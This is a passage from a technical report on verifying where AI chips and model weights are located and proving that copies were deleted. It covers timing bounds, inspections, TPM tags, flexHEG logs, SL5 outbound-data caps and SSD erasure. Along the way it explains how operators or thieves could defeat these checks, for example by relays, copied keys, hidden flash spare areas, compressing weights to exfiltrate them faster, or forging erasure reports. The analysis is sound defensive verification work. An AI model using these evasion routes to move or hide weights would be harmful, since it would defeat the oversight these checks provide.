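The simplest method is to store the machine's location in the machine itself. In the trusted geolocation approach that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) developed for cloud servers, an installer writes a tag representing a location, such as "country X, building B, rack 14", into the server's TPM. Each time the server starts, measured firmware extends one of the TPM's registers with the tag, so the signed report covers the tag as well as the software. The verifier compares the tag with an approved list, and a scheduling program can use the same check to keep a workload off servers outside country X.

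The signature shows only that somebody once wrote "building B" into this TPM. If someone moves the server to building C, the tag goes with it, and every later report still lists building B. The method is good at catching mistakes, such as a scheduler picking a server in the wrong region, and that may be enough for an operator that trusts its own installers. An outsider can strengthen the method a little by watching the TPM's restart count, since moving a server usually means unplugging it. A restart that the operator did not announce would be a reason to check the location by other means.

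### An inventory of inspected racks

An inspector can check a machine's location in person instead of relying on the installer's word. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how this could work for AI chips that the United States lets companies export only to approved destinations. Before the visit, the company supplies a list of serial numbers and a map of the racks. The inspectors then check a random sample of chips against the list.

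Serial numbers are easy to fake. Avellar and Grunewald recount a 2026 US indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. It alleges that the conspirators shipped the real servers to China, then showed inspectors non-working replicas with copied labels and serial-number stickers. Avellar and Grunewald suggest screening with serial numbers and confirming with an attestation from a powered-on chip.

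To support a storage claim, an inspector can link a processor's key to a place by testing the server in person. The inspector picks a server in building B, disconnects it from every network, connects a laptop and sends a nonce. If the server returns a report signed with processor key H2, the reply must have come from equipment in the room, unless there is a hidden radio. The inspector records the key and the rack, then seals the rack. Later remote attestations signed with H2 refer to a machine that the inspector has seen in building B. An inspector could test the example model's four servers in an afternoon, but could check only a sample in a data centre with 100,000 accelerators.

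The record is only as recent as the auditor's last visit. Between visits, the auditor could use fixed cameras that digitally sign their footage and are in each other's view, or direct an employee to carry a camera through the building. AI-generated video is a serious threat to this kind of inspection, so the auditor might ask the employee to hold up a code the auditor has just made up.

Avellar and Grunewald also propose asking the owner to send a randomly chosen chip to a nearby US embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. They argue that this would add little to normal maintenance, since one fleet of 1,056 accelerators already replaced about 0.45% of its chips each year. But two days is long enough to fly a chip in from another continent. They suggest requiring an established courier, which makes it harder to send the chip from an unauthorised place.

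### Timing signed replies

A landmark is a server at a known position. It sends the machine a nonce, the machine signs the nonce with its hardware key and returns it, and the landmark measures the time *T* between sending and receiving. No signal travels faster than light in a vacuum, so the distance *d* to the responder satisfies

d ≤ c × T / 2

where *c* is about 300 km per millisecond. In a round trip of 1 ms, a signal covers at most 300 km, so the responder is within 150 km. Light in glass fibre travels about two-thirds as fast, which reduces the distance to about 100 km.

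| Round trip | Greatest distance, vacuum | Greatest distance, fibre |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 ms | 1.5 km | 1 km |
| 0.1 ms | 15 km | 10 km |
| 1 ms | 150 km | 100 km |
| 5 ms | 750 km | 500 km |
| 20 ms | 3,000 km | 2,000 km |

A verifier who distrusts the operator should use the vacuum figures, because radio signals travel through air at almost the speed of light in a vacuum. The fibre figures hold only if the operator has no radio link.

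The machine is usually much closer than the bound, because cables don't run straight, routers hold messages in queues, and signing takes time. A cautious verifier still doesn't subtract the signing time, because the operator may sign faster than the verifier assumes. Suppose the round trip takes 3 ms, which gives a bound of 450 km. Subtracting 2 ms for the signature would reduce the bound to 150 km, but if the operator can sign in 0.5 ms, the machine could be 375 km away. The verifier can safely repeat the measurement and keep the shortest time, because queues can only add delay.

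Each landmark's measurement limits the machine to a disk on the map, and the machine must be where all the disks overlap. The measurements prove that the machine is in country X only if the whole overlap lies inside the border. On most networks, they cannot narrow the location to a single building. Even a delay of 0.01 ms from a landmark inside building B would not rule out a building across the street.

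*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports a test of this method on a rented cloud machine, with 11 decoy data-centre locations around the world. The measurements were consistent with the true site and ruled out nine of the decoys. Ruling out the other two would have required closer landmarks or faster paths.

#### Delay can only add distance

An operator can make a machine look farther away than it is by delaying its reply. A 10 ms delay adds 1,500 km to the radius of the disk in which the machine could be. The operator can't make the machine look nearer by replying early, because the reply has to contain a number that has not yet arrived. With an ordinary ping, the operator can reply early if the sender's message is predictable.

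This makes timing useful to an operator who wants to prove that a machine is in country X. It is poor evidence against an operator who doesn't cooperate, since a smuggler can delay the replies or stop them. A regulator can draw a conclusion from missing replies only if a rule requires the operator to prove the machine's location, for example once a week.

Avellar and Grunewald warn that operators could also shorten delays with unused fibre and fast interconnects to make a chip appear to be somewhere else. The warning applies to verifiers who convert delay into distance using typical internet speeds. If ordinary traffic in a region takes 1 ms for every 50 km, a chip 100 km away on a direct fibre line will seem to be 50 km away. Faster connections do not affect the light-speed bound, because it already assumes the fastest possible path.

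The verifier must also know where the landmarks are. In the test with decoys, one of the 169 probes that responded reported a round trip of under 1 ms, although its registered location was too far away for that to be possible. The location had been registered incorrectly, and a calculation that looked for agreement among most of the probes discarded its measurement. Deliberate lies are harder to handle. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024) proposes signed delay measurements and a way to combine them that tolerates a large share of dishonest participants.

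#### Relays and copied keys

A timed signature shows that the key was used near the landmark. If the server with the weights is 2,000 km away, the operator can't make it seem closer by putting a relay beside the landmark. The relay can't sign, so it has to forward each nonce to the server and wait at least 13 ms for the answer.

If the verifier accepts any genuine chip, the relay can succeed by forwarding the nonce to a different genuine chip nearby. The landmark must therefore require a particular key, such as H2. The verifier also needs evidence that the machine with this key is the one running the model. The combined reports from the processor and accelerators can provide that evidence.

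The argument fails if someone copies the key, because an ordinary computer next to the landmark could use a copy of H2 to answer in time while the real chip worked in another country. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, take this threat seriously because NVIDIA did not design its confidential-computing protection to withstand advanced physical attacks.

One proposed method identifies an accelerator by tiny manufacturing differences. Processors within the accelerator race to increase a shared counter, and the order in which they succeed forms a fingerprint. The verifier records fingerprints for many random seeds before the accelerator is sold, and later asks for one of them. In a test with 24 NVIDIA H200 accelerators, a single run identified the right one 98.8% of the time. Taking the better match of two runs raised this to 100%.

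Each run of the program took about 2.9 seconds, so an operator who made it 1% faster would gain 29 ms, enough to hide a move of 4,350 km. Tee and Happel acknowledge that the protocol fails if an operator can speed up or simulate the fingerprint. They did not test whether fingerprints stay the same after transport or at different temperatures. For now, the method is better suited to checking which chip an inspector is looking at than to measuring how far away a chip is.

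### Chip-location proposals, products and law

The idea of locating AI chips by timing their responses comes largely from *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which Brass and Aarne wrote in 2024 for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank. They wanted to help regulators find missing chips and decide where to send investigators. After comparing several methods, they judged delay-based schemes the most promising.

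Using the 2024 report's estimates, Avellar and Grunewald write that chipmakers would need less than $1 million to develop the firmware and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year to run the landmarks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in 2025 that such a system would take two to four years and called its precision relatively low. Avellar and Grunewald expect it to be feasible in about a year and note that developers have already built a rudimentary version for NVIDIA's H100.

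Timing can locate a chip only while it is running and connected to a network, so it can't find one stored in a warehouse. It also can't work from outside a Weight Enclave, the isolated network in one facility that the draft SL5 standard prescribes for the most carefully guarded weights. The enclave's operator would have to allow a landmark inside the building or rely on inspection.

#### NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence

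Fleet Intelligence is NVIDIA's free monitoring service for its data-centre chips. A program on each server sends readings to NVIDIA's cloud, where the owner can view machines grouped by the physical or cloud location they were enrolled under. NVIDIA also checks signed measurements from the chips daily or on request. This attestation covers the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, but not older Hopper chips such as the H100 and H200.

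Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that NVIDIA has developed software that estimates a chip's position from network delays and other readings. NVIDIA's description of Fleet Intelligence doesn't mention any such measurement. Anyone who relies on the service should ask whether a site name in its records comes from timing or from the person who enrolled the server, since a name that person entered is only a location tag.

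NVIDIA at first made the service optional, except for a reported requirement that Southeast Asian cloud companies use it if they wanted official partner status. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it would require the service for "neoclouds" outside the United States, which are companies that rent out computing power on its chips. The purpose is to let them verify the identity and location of their chips in audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that enforces US export controls. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) notes that NVIDIA had not announced a start date, the chip generations covered or the consequences of refusing. NVIDIA says the service already covers more than 100,000 accelerators. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that NVIDIA also plans physical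 checks at customers' sites, which suggests that it does not consider software sufficient.

#### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make locating chips a legal requirement in the United States. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that by November the Senate had added it to its version of the annual defence bill. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reports that in early December the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to include it in the final version. The Act was then close to becoming law, but Congress still had to pass the defence bill.

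Eastland writes that the Act would direct the Commerce Department to require "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent abroad. A company might therefore comply by keeping an inventory, without ever timing a signal to locate its chips. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for it, quotes a clause that bars reading the Act as requiring a kill switch or geofencing.

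The Act concerns only the location of chips. A developer could use the resulting records to support a claim about where its servers are, but would need separate evidence that those servers run the model.

### Binding a virtual machine to a known data centre

Locating a server to within a circle on a map can't show whether it is in a guarded data centre or a rented garage nearby. This matters because Intel's and AMD's TEEs aren't meant to resist active tampering with the hardware. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) proposes "data center execution assurance", in which the chipmaker vouches for the processor and a cloud provider vouches for the location by issuing certificates for the TPMs in its servers.

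Simply asking for both reports is not enough. An operator could run the confidential virtual machine on hardware at home and forward the TPM requests to a genuine server rented from the cloud. Each report would have a valid signature, but they would describe different machines. Rezabek and colleagues call this a mix-and-match attack. For a customer who rents a whole server, they counter it as follows:

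1. At start-up, an Intel feature called TXT measures the hypervisor and the program that provides a virtual TPM, and extends two registers of the physical TPM.
2. The virtual TPM creates a signing key that works only while those registers hold the expected values. The physical TPM signs a hash of its public half.
3. The confidential virtual machine puts the hash of the same public key into its own report, which the processor's attestation system signs.
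4. The verifier checks both certificate chains, the nonce and the key hash, and confirms that the two sets of start-up measurements agree.

If the operator substitutes a report from another TPM, the key hash no longer matches. Matching measurements are weaker evidence, because two servers with identical software produce identical values, as Rezabek and colleagues acknowledge. A careful verifier would also compare the hardware identifier in Intel's report with a list of the provider's processors, but providers may not want to share such lists.

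In an ordinary cloud virtual machine, the provider runs the virtual TPM and issues its certificates, so anyone relying on the result must trust the provider. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a provider would lose more in reputation and revenue by attacking its own servers than it could gain. That assumption is reasonable for a developer that rents machines from a large cloud company, but much less convincing to a treaty partner who suspects that the provider and the developer are working together.

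The prototype ran on Google's cloud with Intel TDX. The design does not yet work with AMD's SEV-SNP, which lacks registers for measurements made after launch.

The virtual TPM's certificates often name the cloud region and availability zone. Rezabek and colleagues treat this as a privacy problem and suggest that the virtual machine check the certificates itself and reveal only whether they passed. A storage claim needs the location detail, which could support a statement that a server is in country X. But the certificate, like a location tag, stays the same if someone moves the server, and the design assumes that the provider clears sensitive keys from hardware that leaves its protection. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement, a signed statement linking a processor to the organisation that owns it, is less useful because the owner may have data centres in many countries.

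### The location of the chip and the location of the file

Suppose evidence from an inspector, a landmark and a cloud provider confirms that the second server is in building B. The copy of key W-2 that the broker sealed to this server is then in building B too, and so are the decrypted weights in its memory, provided the measured software keeps them there. But the server could read the ciphertext over a network from a storage system in country Y, and caches and backups could hold further copies. Location evidence for the chip doesn't show where any copy of the ciphertext is.

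Researchers studied the location of files long before they studied the location of AI chips. When Benson, Dowsley and Shacham wrote *Do You Know Where Your Cloud Files Are?* (2011), customers of storage services such as Amazon S3 could already verify that a file was available. They could not use the protocols of the time to check whether the provider kept copies on several drives or in several data centres.

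An auditor can run this kind of test on encrypted weights with only the root hash of a hash tree over the ciphertext, without the key or the file. The auditor requests a randomly chosen 4 KiB block, and the server returns it with the hashes that link it to the root. If 1% of the file is missing, 300 such requests will detect this with a probability of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Timing the replies from a landmark also gives an upper limit on the server's distance from it.

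The limit holds for the file only if the auditor has a landmark close to the site and knows how quickly the provider's drives can find a block. If the auditor allows 1 ms more than the drives need, the provider could fetch each block from another site up to 150 km away. The auditor should therefore know about the provider's other data centres and any private links between them. The result also applies only to the time of the test, since the provider could copy the file to the site shortly before and delete it afterwards.

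*Proofs of Data Residency* states that network noise still makes it difficult to geolocate cloud data accurately and reliably, and it pursues the more modest goal of showing that a whole file is in one server. *File Geolocation via Anchor Timestamping* (2021) proposes a scheme for proving that a file lies within a strict geographic boundary, which can be used, for example, to show that a storage network keeps copies in several regions.

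That use reflects the customers' main worry that a provider might keep too few copies. Someone checking a claim about model weights usually worries that there are too many, and timing responses from a copy in country X can't rule out another copy in country Y.

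## Accounting for other copies and proving deletion

An operator that claims to hold the only copies of its weights needs a complete list of the copies it ever made and good evidence for each deletion. An auditor can check any entry on the list by inspecting a drive or a certificate, but a missing entry is much harder to notice, so the claim depends on how the operator produced the list.

### A ledger of copies

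The list is most convincing if nobody could have made a copy without adding an entry. To ensure this, the weights must be created inside an attested boundary, where software known to the verifier writes the first entry. Every exported copy must be encrypted for a named device before it leaves the boundary, and the key service must log each key release before sending the key. The ledger below applies this to the example model, with invented details.

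| Date in 2026 | Event | Copies left | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Training ends, leaving 40 encrypted checkpoints and the finished file | 41 | Log signed by the attested training software |
| 5 March | Engineers convert the file to 1 byte per parameter | 42 | Log signed by the attested conversion program |
| 9 March | Four servers in building B each receive the finished file | 46 | Signed receipts and four key releases |
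| 2 April | The operator erases the checkpoints | 6 | Drive reports and erasure certificates |
| 20 June | One server's drives fail, and new drives receive a copy | 7 | Repair record and a key release |
| 4 July | A contractor incinerates the failed drives | 6 | Serial numbers and two witnesses |
| 30 July | The operator erases the original file and the conversion | 4 | Drive reports and erasure certificates |

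The copy on the failed drives is the hardest to remove from the ledger. The drives no longer respond to commands, so the operator cannot erase them, and the copy stays listed until someone destroys them. If the operator had returned the drives under warranty, it would have had to rely on the manufacturer to destroy them.

The table counts only files. Running servers also hold copies in memory, which disappear when the power goes off, and the measured software must keep those copies from being written to a drive. The ledger should include backups too, although the Anthropic and Pattern Labs paper leaves them out of scope.

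A gap at the beginning of the ledger is the hardest to repair. If the operator set up the attested boundary a week before training ended, someone could already have copied a late checkpoint, and no later record can rule this out. An operator in that position would do better to start a ledger for its next model than to reconstruct one for the current model.

### flexHEG transfer logs

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes building much of this record into the chips. In the design, called flexHEG, each AI chip shares a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which handles all data going in and out. The guarantee processor can log what it sent and to which other chip. It encrypts each transfer with the recipient's public key, so only the recipient can read it.

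An auditor could then follow the weights from chip to chip. Suppose 512 chips trained the example model and sent it to the eight accelerators in building B. The auditor reads the 512 logs, finds the eight recipients, reads their logs and finds no further transfers. These 520 logs are enough, because a chip outside the group could only have received the weights from a chip inside it. But the auditor needs all 520, since a single missing log could hide a transfer. If someone tampers with a chip, the enclosure wipes the chip's signing key, and the auditor would have to rely on log entries that the chip had signed and sent elsewhere beforehand.

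Petrie and colleagues also describe a way to support claims about what an operator has not done. The chips issue signed receipts for their work, including idle time. If the receipts account for a data centre's full capacity, none was left for an undeclared training run. Receipts could also reveal that an operator had run an unlisted copy of the weights on those chips, but not that it had kept one in storage.

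If the weights are exported unencrypted even once, the log shows that they left but not where they went next. To prevent this, the chips could be configured never to send a model whose training run exceeded a certain size to a device without a guarantee processor.

flexHEG is a design, not a product. Petrie and colleagues call their mechanisms "rough sketches" and are not confident that all of them would be practical. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II*, estimate that chipmakers would need one to four years to add the hardware to all leading designs. Older chips would then remain useful for the most advanced models for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, which makes 3.7 to 7.9 years in total. Adding parts to existing chips or changing their firmware would be faster but easier to defeat.

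Recording past transfers requires less physical protection than some other proposed uses. According to Petrie and Aarne, verification needs only an enclosure that reveals tampering, whereas a promise about future use needs one that disables the chip. They also mention that the companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were already using the TEEs in existing processors to record how a model was trained. Those records depend on the weaker physical protection of ordinary servers.

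### Weight Enclaves and the cap on outbound data

The draft SL5 standard (version 0.1, March 2026) instead limits how much data can leave. Thiergart and colleagues place every system that needs direct access to the weights in a Weight Enclave, whether for training, inference or research into the model's inner workings. Each enclave occupies a single facility and runs only code that the organisation has tested and signed. An organisation may have several enclaves but may not connect them directly by network.

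Signed code alone is not enough. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker could extract data by combining individually permitted operations, and that current accelerators lack a defence against this. The standard therefore requires hardware at the enclave's boundary that caps the rate of outbound data. Any larger transfer must use encrypted physical media, which an auditor can count.

The time needed to send a file is its size in bits divided by the transfer rate. The example model is 1.12 trillion bits, so sending it at 1 Mbit/s would take 1.12 million seconds, or about 13 days.

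| What leaves the enclave | Size | Time at 1 Mbit/s | Time at 16 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example model, 2 bytes per parameter | 140 GB | 13 days | 19 hours |
| Example model, 1 byte per parameter | 70 GB | 6.5 days | 10 hours |
| Example model, 4 bits per parameter | 35 GB | 3.2 days | 5 hours |
| Full checkpoint of the example model | 840 GB | 78 days | 4.9 days |
| Model with a trillion parameters, 2 bytes each | 2 TB | 185 days | 11.6 days |
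| The same model, 4 bits per parameter | 500 GB | 46 days | 2.9 days |

Thiergart and colleagues say the cap assumes that the weights are much larger than the outputs that must cross the boundary, and that the organisation needs other controls if this is false. The assumption holds for a model that a few hundred researchers use internally, which is the kind of use the standard is mainly meant for. It is weaker for a public service. If 10,000 people each receive 50 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, at about 4 bytes per token, the model's replies need 16 Mbit/s. A thief who could use all of that capacity would have the example model in less than a day.

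Compression weakens the assumption further. Developers routinely convert models to 4 bits per parameter with little loss of quality, so a thief inside the enclave could do the same and cut the time to a quarter. A thief who already had an earlier version might need only the differences between the two, which could be smaller still. The cap should therefore be based on the smallest version worth stealing.

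Even 13 days for the full file is short, since the attackers the standard is meant to stop might spend years on an operation. For the example model to take two years to copy out, the cap would have to be about 18 kbit/s, which is enough for roughly 550 tokens a second, or eleven of the users above. The standard suggests ways to work within a low cap, such as removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers and sending only aggregated results. It also requires further defences, such as monitoring for data hidden inside ordinary-looking outputs.

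For an exclusivity claim, the cap sets a limit that does not depend on anyone's log. At 1 Mbit/s, at most 75.6 GB can leave in a week. An auditor who has inspected the boundary hardware can conclude that, one week after training, nobody has sent the whole 140 GB file over that link. The 70 GB conversion would just have fit within the limit. As the weeks pass, the argument depends increasingly on what the permitted traffic contained. The cap also does not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a memory stick, so the standard combines it with guarded rooms and a ban on entering them alone.

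### Cryptographic tests of stored files

Cryptographers have developed several ways to test a server's claims about the data it holds. These methods can check whether entries on the ledger are true, but none of them can detect an unlisted copy elsewhere.

#### Possession and retrievability

A proof of possession checks that a server still has a file without transferring all of it. The hash-tree test in the previous section is a simple version. If 1% of the blocks are missing, checking 460 random blocks will detect the loss with 99% probability, regardless of the file's size.

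The server doesn't have to send the blocks. Before storing the file, its owner uses a secret key to compute a short tag for each block. The verifier later chooses some blocks at random and a random multiplier for each. The server multiplies each chosen block by its multiplier, adds up the results, combines the tags in a matching way and returns the two short results. It cannot produce a valid pair without the chosen blocks. *Accelerating Secure and Verifiable Data Deletion in Cloud Storage via SGX and Blockchain* (Li and Ni, 2023) describes a cloud storage design that uses such tags.

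These checks are bad at finding small losses. If one of the example model's 34 million blocks is missing, 460 checks have about a 0.001% chance of detecting it. A proof of retrievability first adds redundant data to the file, so that anyone can rebuild it after a loss small enough that the checks are likely to miss it.

Both methods assume that the server cannot predict which blocks the verifier will choose, and that whoever computed the tags had the right file. They show that the server can obtain the data, though possibly from another machine.

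#### Encryption at rest

An outsider may also want to know whether a server stores a file encrypted. Asking for blocks of ciphertext is a weak test, because a server that stores plaintext and knows the key can encrypt the blocks when the request arrives.

Hourglass schemes use a time limit to detect a server that keeps only the plaintext of a file it should store encrypted. The server encrypts the file, applies a second transformation that makes each output block depend on many input blocks, and stores the result. The verifier later requests random blocks and allows just enough time to read them from a drive. A server that kept only the plaintext would have to redo much of the transformation for each request, so it would miss the deadline.

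The verifier needs a good estimate of the server's hardware speed. More importantly, the server can still store the plaintext alongside the transformed file. The scheme relies on the cost of the extra storage to discourage this. That is sensible for a cloud company that stores petabytes of customers' photographs and wants to save money, but the extra space for a 140 GB weight file costs almost nothing compared with the value of the model.

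Li and Ni's design, SevDel, uses a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A cloud server receives a file in plaintext and encrypts it inside an Intel TEE. The owner then samples some blocks, and the server proves that their ciphertexts contain the data the owner originally tagged. The provider also deposits money, which a blockchain program pays to the owner if the provider leaks the file.

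SevDel is a poor fit for model weights. The penalty applies only if the owner finds a leaked copy of the ciphertext, whereas a thief would want the plaintext. Li and Ni also assume that the provider is rational and keeps to its agreement, so the proof doesn't rule out the provider keeping the plaintext it received. The cipher would also make the file much larger, because it can only decrypt small numbers efficiently and turns each one into two large numbers. If it encrypted 4 bytes at a time and each large number took up 48 bytes, the example file would grow from 140 GB to 3.4 TB.

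#### Secure erasure

In a proof of secure erasure, the verifier sends a device enough random data to fill its entire memory, then asks for a hash of that data combined with a fresh random number. Random data does not compress, so a device that returns the correct hash has no room left for what it held before.

The verifier must know exactly how much memory the device has and must prevent it from getting help from another machine. Both conditions are realistic for a simple sensor with a fixed amount of memory, but an SSD could pass the test while copies of the example model remain in its spare flash, which the host cannot fill.

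### Why overwriting fails on flash

Overwriting a file replaces it on a magnetic disk, but on flash the old version remains until garbage collection. NIST's draft *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (July 2025) warns that people who still overwrite flash drives out of habit may leave data exposed. Most ledger entries that record a copy's deletion therefore depend on the drive's own deletion functions.

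Overwriting the whole drive works better but can miss flash that the host cannot address. Ahn and Lee (2021), in *Forensic Issues and Techniques to Improve Security in SSD with Flex Capacity Feature*, say this spare area is generally 7% to 25%. Some drives let their owner change its size, and one product with 1 TB of flash can offer the user 960 GB, 800 GB or 480 GB. Ahn and Lee describe an attacker who shrinks the spare area and then reads stale data from the released space with ordinary commands. An attacker could also resize the spare area to hide data. With the drive set to 480 GB, the remaining 520 GB could hold three copies of the example model. Both attacks require control over the software that manages the drive's capacity.

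A drive may hold stale copies of weights even if nobody changes them and no other file shares their blocks. Ren, Du and colleagues (2026) explain in *Device-Level Optimization Techniques for Solid-State Drives* that drives spread wear evenly by moving rarely changed data to heavily worn blocks, which frees less worn blocks for frequently changed data. A weight file is an obvious candidate for this. Drives also replace defective blocks with spare ones, and a retired block may still contain the last data written to it.

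Telling the drive that a file is no longer needed (the TRIM command on many SSDs) doesn't ensure that the drive erases the data right away. Ahn and Lee (2022), in *Security of IoT Device*, argue that manufacturers have reason to delay erasure, because each erasure uses power and wears out the flash. Until the data is erased, anyone who takes over the drive's controller can read it without opening the drive.

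One proposed way to check a block after deletion is to compare its contents with the original data and count the bits that differ. The block passes only if more bits differ than the drive's error correction can repair, because otherwise the original could be recovered. This check requires direct access to the flash and a copy of the deleted data, so it suits a manufacturer's laboratory better than an outside auditor.

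### Tests of drives' erase commands

A drive's firmware can access all of its flash, so a built-in erase command should be more reliable than overwriting. In 2011, Wei, Grupp and colleagues tested this in *Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives*. They filled 12 drives with recognisable patterns, erased them, took them apart and read the chips directly. Their equipment cost $1,000 to build, and they estimated that a simpler version would cost $200.

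Eight of the drives supported the standard erase commands of the time. One encrypted its data, so the researchers could not tell whether the erasure had worked. Of the other seven, four erased everything reliably. Two had a bug that could leave almost all the data in place, although they correctly reported that the command had failed. The last drive reported success, but all its data was still there, and a computer could open the file system as usual.

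Overwriting the whole drive twice with software was usually enough to erase it, but one drive still held about 1 GB of old data after 20 passes. No method for deleting a single file worked. In a separate test with 1,000 small files, some files had up to 16 stale copies.

These drives are long out of date, so their failure rate is weak evidence about products on sale today. The tests still show that a drive's report of success does not prove the data was erased, and that encryption makes erasure harder to check, because ciphertext looks the same whether or not its key still exists. *Challenges in Reliably Sanitizing Solid State Disks* (Wei and Swanson, 2012) presents a method called Scramble and Finally Erase, which combines encryption with a final erasure of the flash.

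None of the 12 drives supported a command, then only proposed, that erases every block containing user data, including blocks the host cannot address. NVMe drives can now offer this as a sanitise operation called block erase, alongside overwrite and cryptographic erase. A later addition to the NVMe standard, media verification, lets the drive pause after sanitising so that the host can read back what remains.

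Reading back the contents would have exposed the 2011 drive that wrongly reported success. This check is weaker against a dishonest operator, who could alter the firmware to return zeros while keeping the data. The host also reads by logical address, so it cannot inspect the spare area. The result is therefore most useful to an outsider when combined with an attestation of the drive's firmware.

An auditor should also check which erasure method a certificate refers to. KillDisk, a seller of erasure software, acknowledges that overwriting from the host does not meet NIST's stricter requirements for flash, and says its next major release will add the NVMe sanitise operations.

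### NIST's guidance on sanitisation

The current US guidance is Revision 2 of NIST's SP 800-88, which Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025), in *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, published in September 2025 to replace a version from 2014. The July draft sorts methods by the effort an attacker would need to recover the data:

- *Clear* protects against simple recovery through the drive's normal interface. Overwriting falls into this category.
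- *Purge* makes recovery infeasible even with the best laboratory techniques, but may leave the drive usable. Block erase and cryptographic erasure can achieve this.
- *Destroy* makes recovery equally infeasible and leaves the drive unusable, for example by melting or incineration.

Valuable weights need purging or destruction, because a thief could realistically use a laboratory to recover them. The draft advises against shredding or pulverising drives that held anything but the least sensitive data, because even a small fragment of a modern chip can hold a lot of data. It also warns that a bent or punctured drive may still have readable parts.

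According to NIST, the final version no longer gives detailed instructions for any technique except cryptographic erasure. It refers readers instead to the IEEE 2883 standard, to specifications from the US National Security Agency or to a standard that their own organisation has approved. It also covers how far to trust a vendor's implementation, which matters because, as the draft notes, anyone who uses a sanitise command relies on the vendor to have implemented it properly. In *NIST 800-88 Rev.2*, an article for the erasure company Blancco, Connolly points out that the revision separates verification from validation. An operator who gets a message that the command completed must therefore still judge whether the data is beyond recovery.

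### Cryptographic erasure

Cryptographic erasure leaves the ciphertext in place and destroys every copy of the key. Destroying a 32-byte key takes far less time than erasing a drive, and according to the NIST draft, cryptographic erasure may be the only option for cloud storage, where customers cannot access the physical drives.

The effect of destroying a key depends on what the key protects. Destroying a self-encrypting drive's internal key makes everything on that drive unreadable, including stale copies in the spare area, but doesn't affect copies elsewhere. Key W-2 in the earlier example protects the weights wherever the ciphertext goes, so destroying every copy of W-2 makes every copy of that ciphertext useless, including those missing from the ledger. This is the only method of deletion that works on copies nobody knows about.

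The operator then has to account for the key as carefully as it would for the files. Suppose W-2 exists in two key brokers, on an offline backup card and in the memory of four servers. The operator shuts down the servers, has the brokers' hardware modules erase the key and destroys the card in front of witnesses, which removes these seven copies. If an administrator wrote down an eighth copy when the operator created the key, the erasure fails without anyone noticing.

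Flash can make even a key hard to delete. If software saved W-2 to an ordinary SSD and later overwrote it, a stale copy could remain in the chips. The NIST draft says self-encrypting drives have an advantage here, because their controllers can directly address the location where the key is stored. SevDel keeps the key in a TEE and deletes it by destroying that environment. This works only if the software inside never exported or backed up the key, which a verifier would have to confirm from the software's measured code. Revision 2 allows an outside system to manage keys only under certain conditions, and adds guidance on erasing the keys themselves.

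Cryptographic erasure has no effect on data that reached the drive unencrypted, such as a swap file or crash dump with readable weights, so it makes sense to use more than one method. When the operator retires the example model, it could first destroy W-2, then run a block erase on all eight drives in building B and read them back. Destroying W-2 makes unknown copies of the ciphertext unreadable, and the block erase removes any plaintext on the known drives.

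Combining methods can also reduce the overhead of deleting data continuously while a drive is in use. Liu and Aghaei Khouzani (2017) designed a scheme that chooses between erasing blocks and destroying keys, depending on which adds less overhead for the data concerned. In their experiments, its overhead was 71% lower than that of erasure alone and 37% lower than that of a purely cryptographic method, and it deleted all invalid data. This would be more useful for a training cluster that discards an encrypted checkpoint every few hours than for a server that replaces its model twice a year.

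## What the evidence asks the verifier to trust

Every piece of evidence about stored weights, from a launch measurement to an erasure report, depends on something the verifier has to accept without proof. Whether accepting it is reasonable depends on the opponent. A thief faces an operator that wants to protect the weights and has guards, locks and logs to help do so. A dishonest operator, which wants the verifier to believe a false claim, owns the machines, employs the guards and can spend years experimenting on spare servers in private.

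Chip makers designed commercial TEEs for customers who rent servers and worry about the software on the host. Gloria Z warns that treaty verification is much harder, because the inspected state has physical access to the chips and may influence the companies that make them.

### The assumptions in order

The table lists the assumptions in the order the evidence depends on them.

| What the verifier trusts | What a failure would let someone forge | How it might come to light |
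|---|---|---|
| The chip maker's signing keys and honesty | A valid report for any software on any machine, even one that does not exist | The report names a chip that no inspector has seen, or someone at the company talks |
| The manufacturing chain | Normal-looking reports from a chip with a hidden backdoor | Laboratory examination of sample chips, with some luck |
| The firmware of processor, accelerator and drive | False measurements, or a report of an erasure that never happened | Researchers publish a flaw, or the firmware's hash differs from the published one |
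| The measured software | A true report about software that leaks the weights | Someone reviews the source code |
| The reference values | Approval of the wrong software | An outsider rebuilds the software and gets a different hash |
| The key-release administrator | A key release that looks authorised | An outsider's copy of the log differs from the administrator's |
| The verifier's independence | A favourable result that the evidence does not support | A second verifier checks the same evidence |
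| Physical protection of the machine | Any report from that machine, signed with its extracted key | Broken seals, camera footage or an inspection |

A failure near the top of the table usually undermines every row below it. Physical protection is in the last row, but losing it can also undermine the first, because someone who extracts a chip's signing key can forge that chip's reports just as the maker could.

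#### Chip makers and factories

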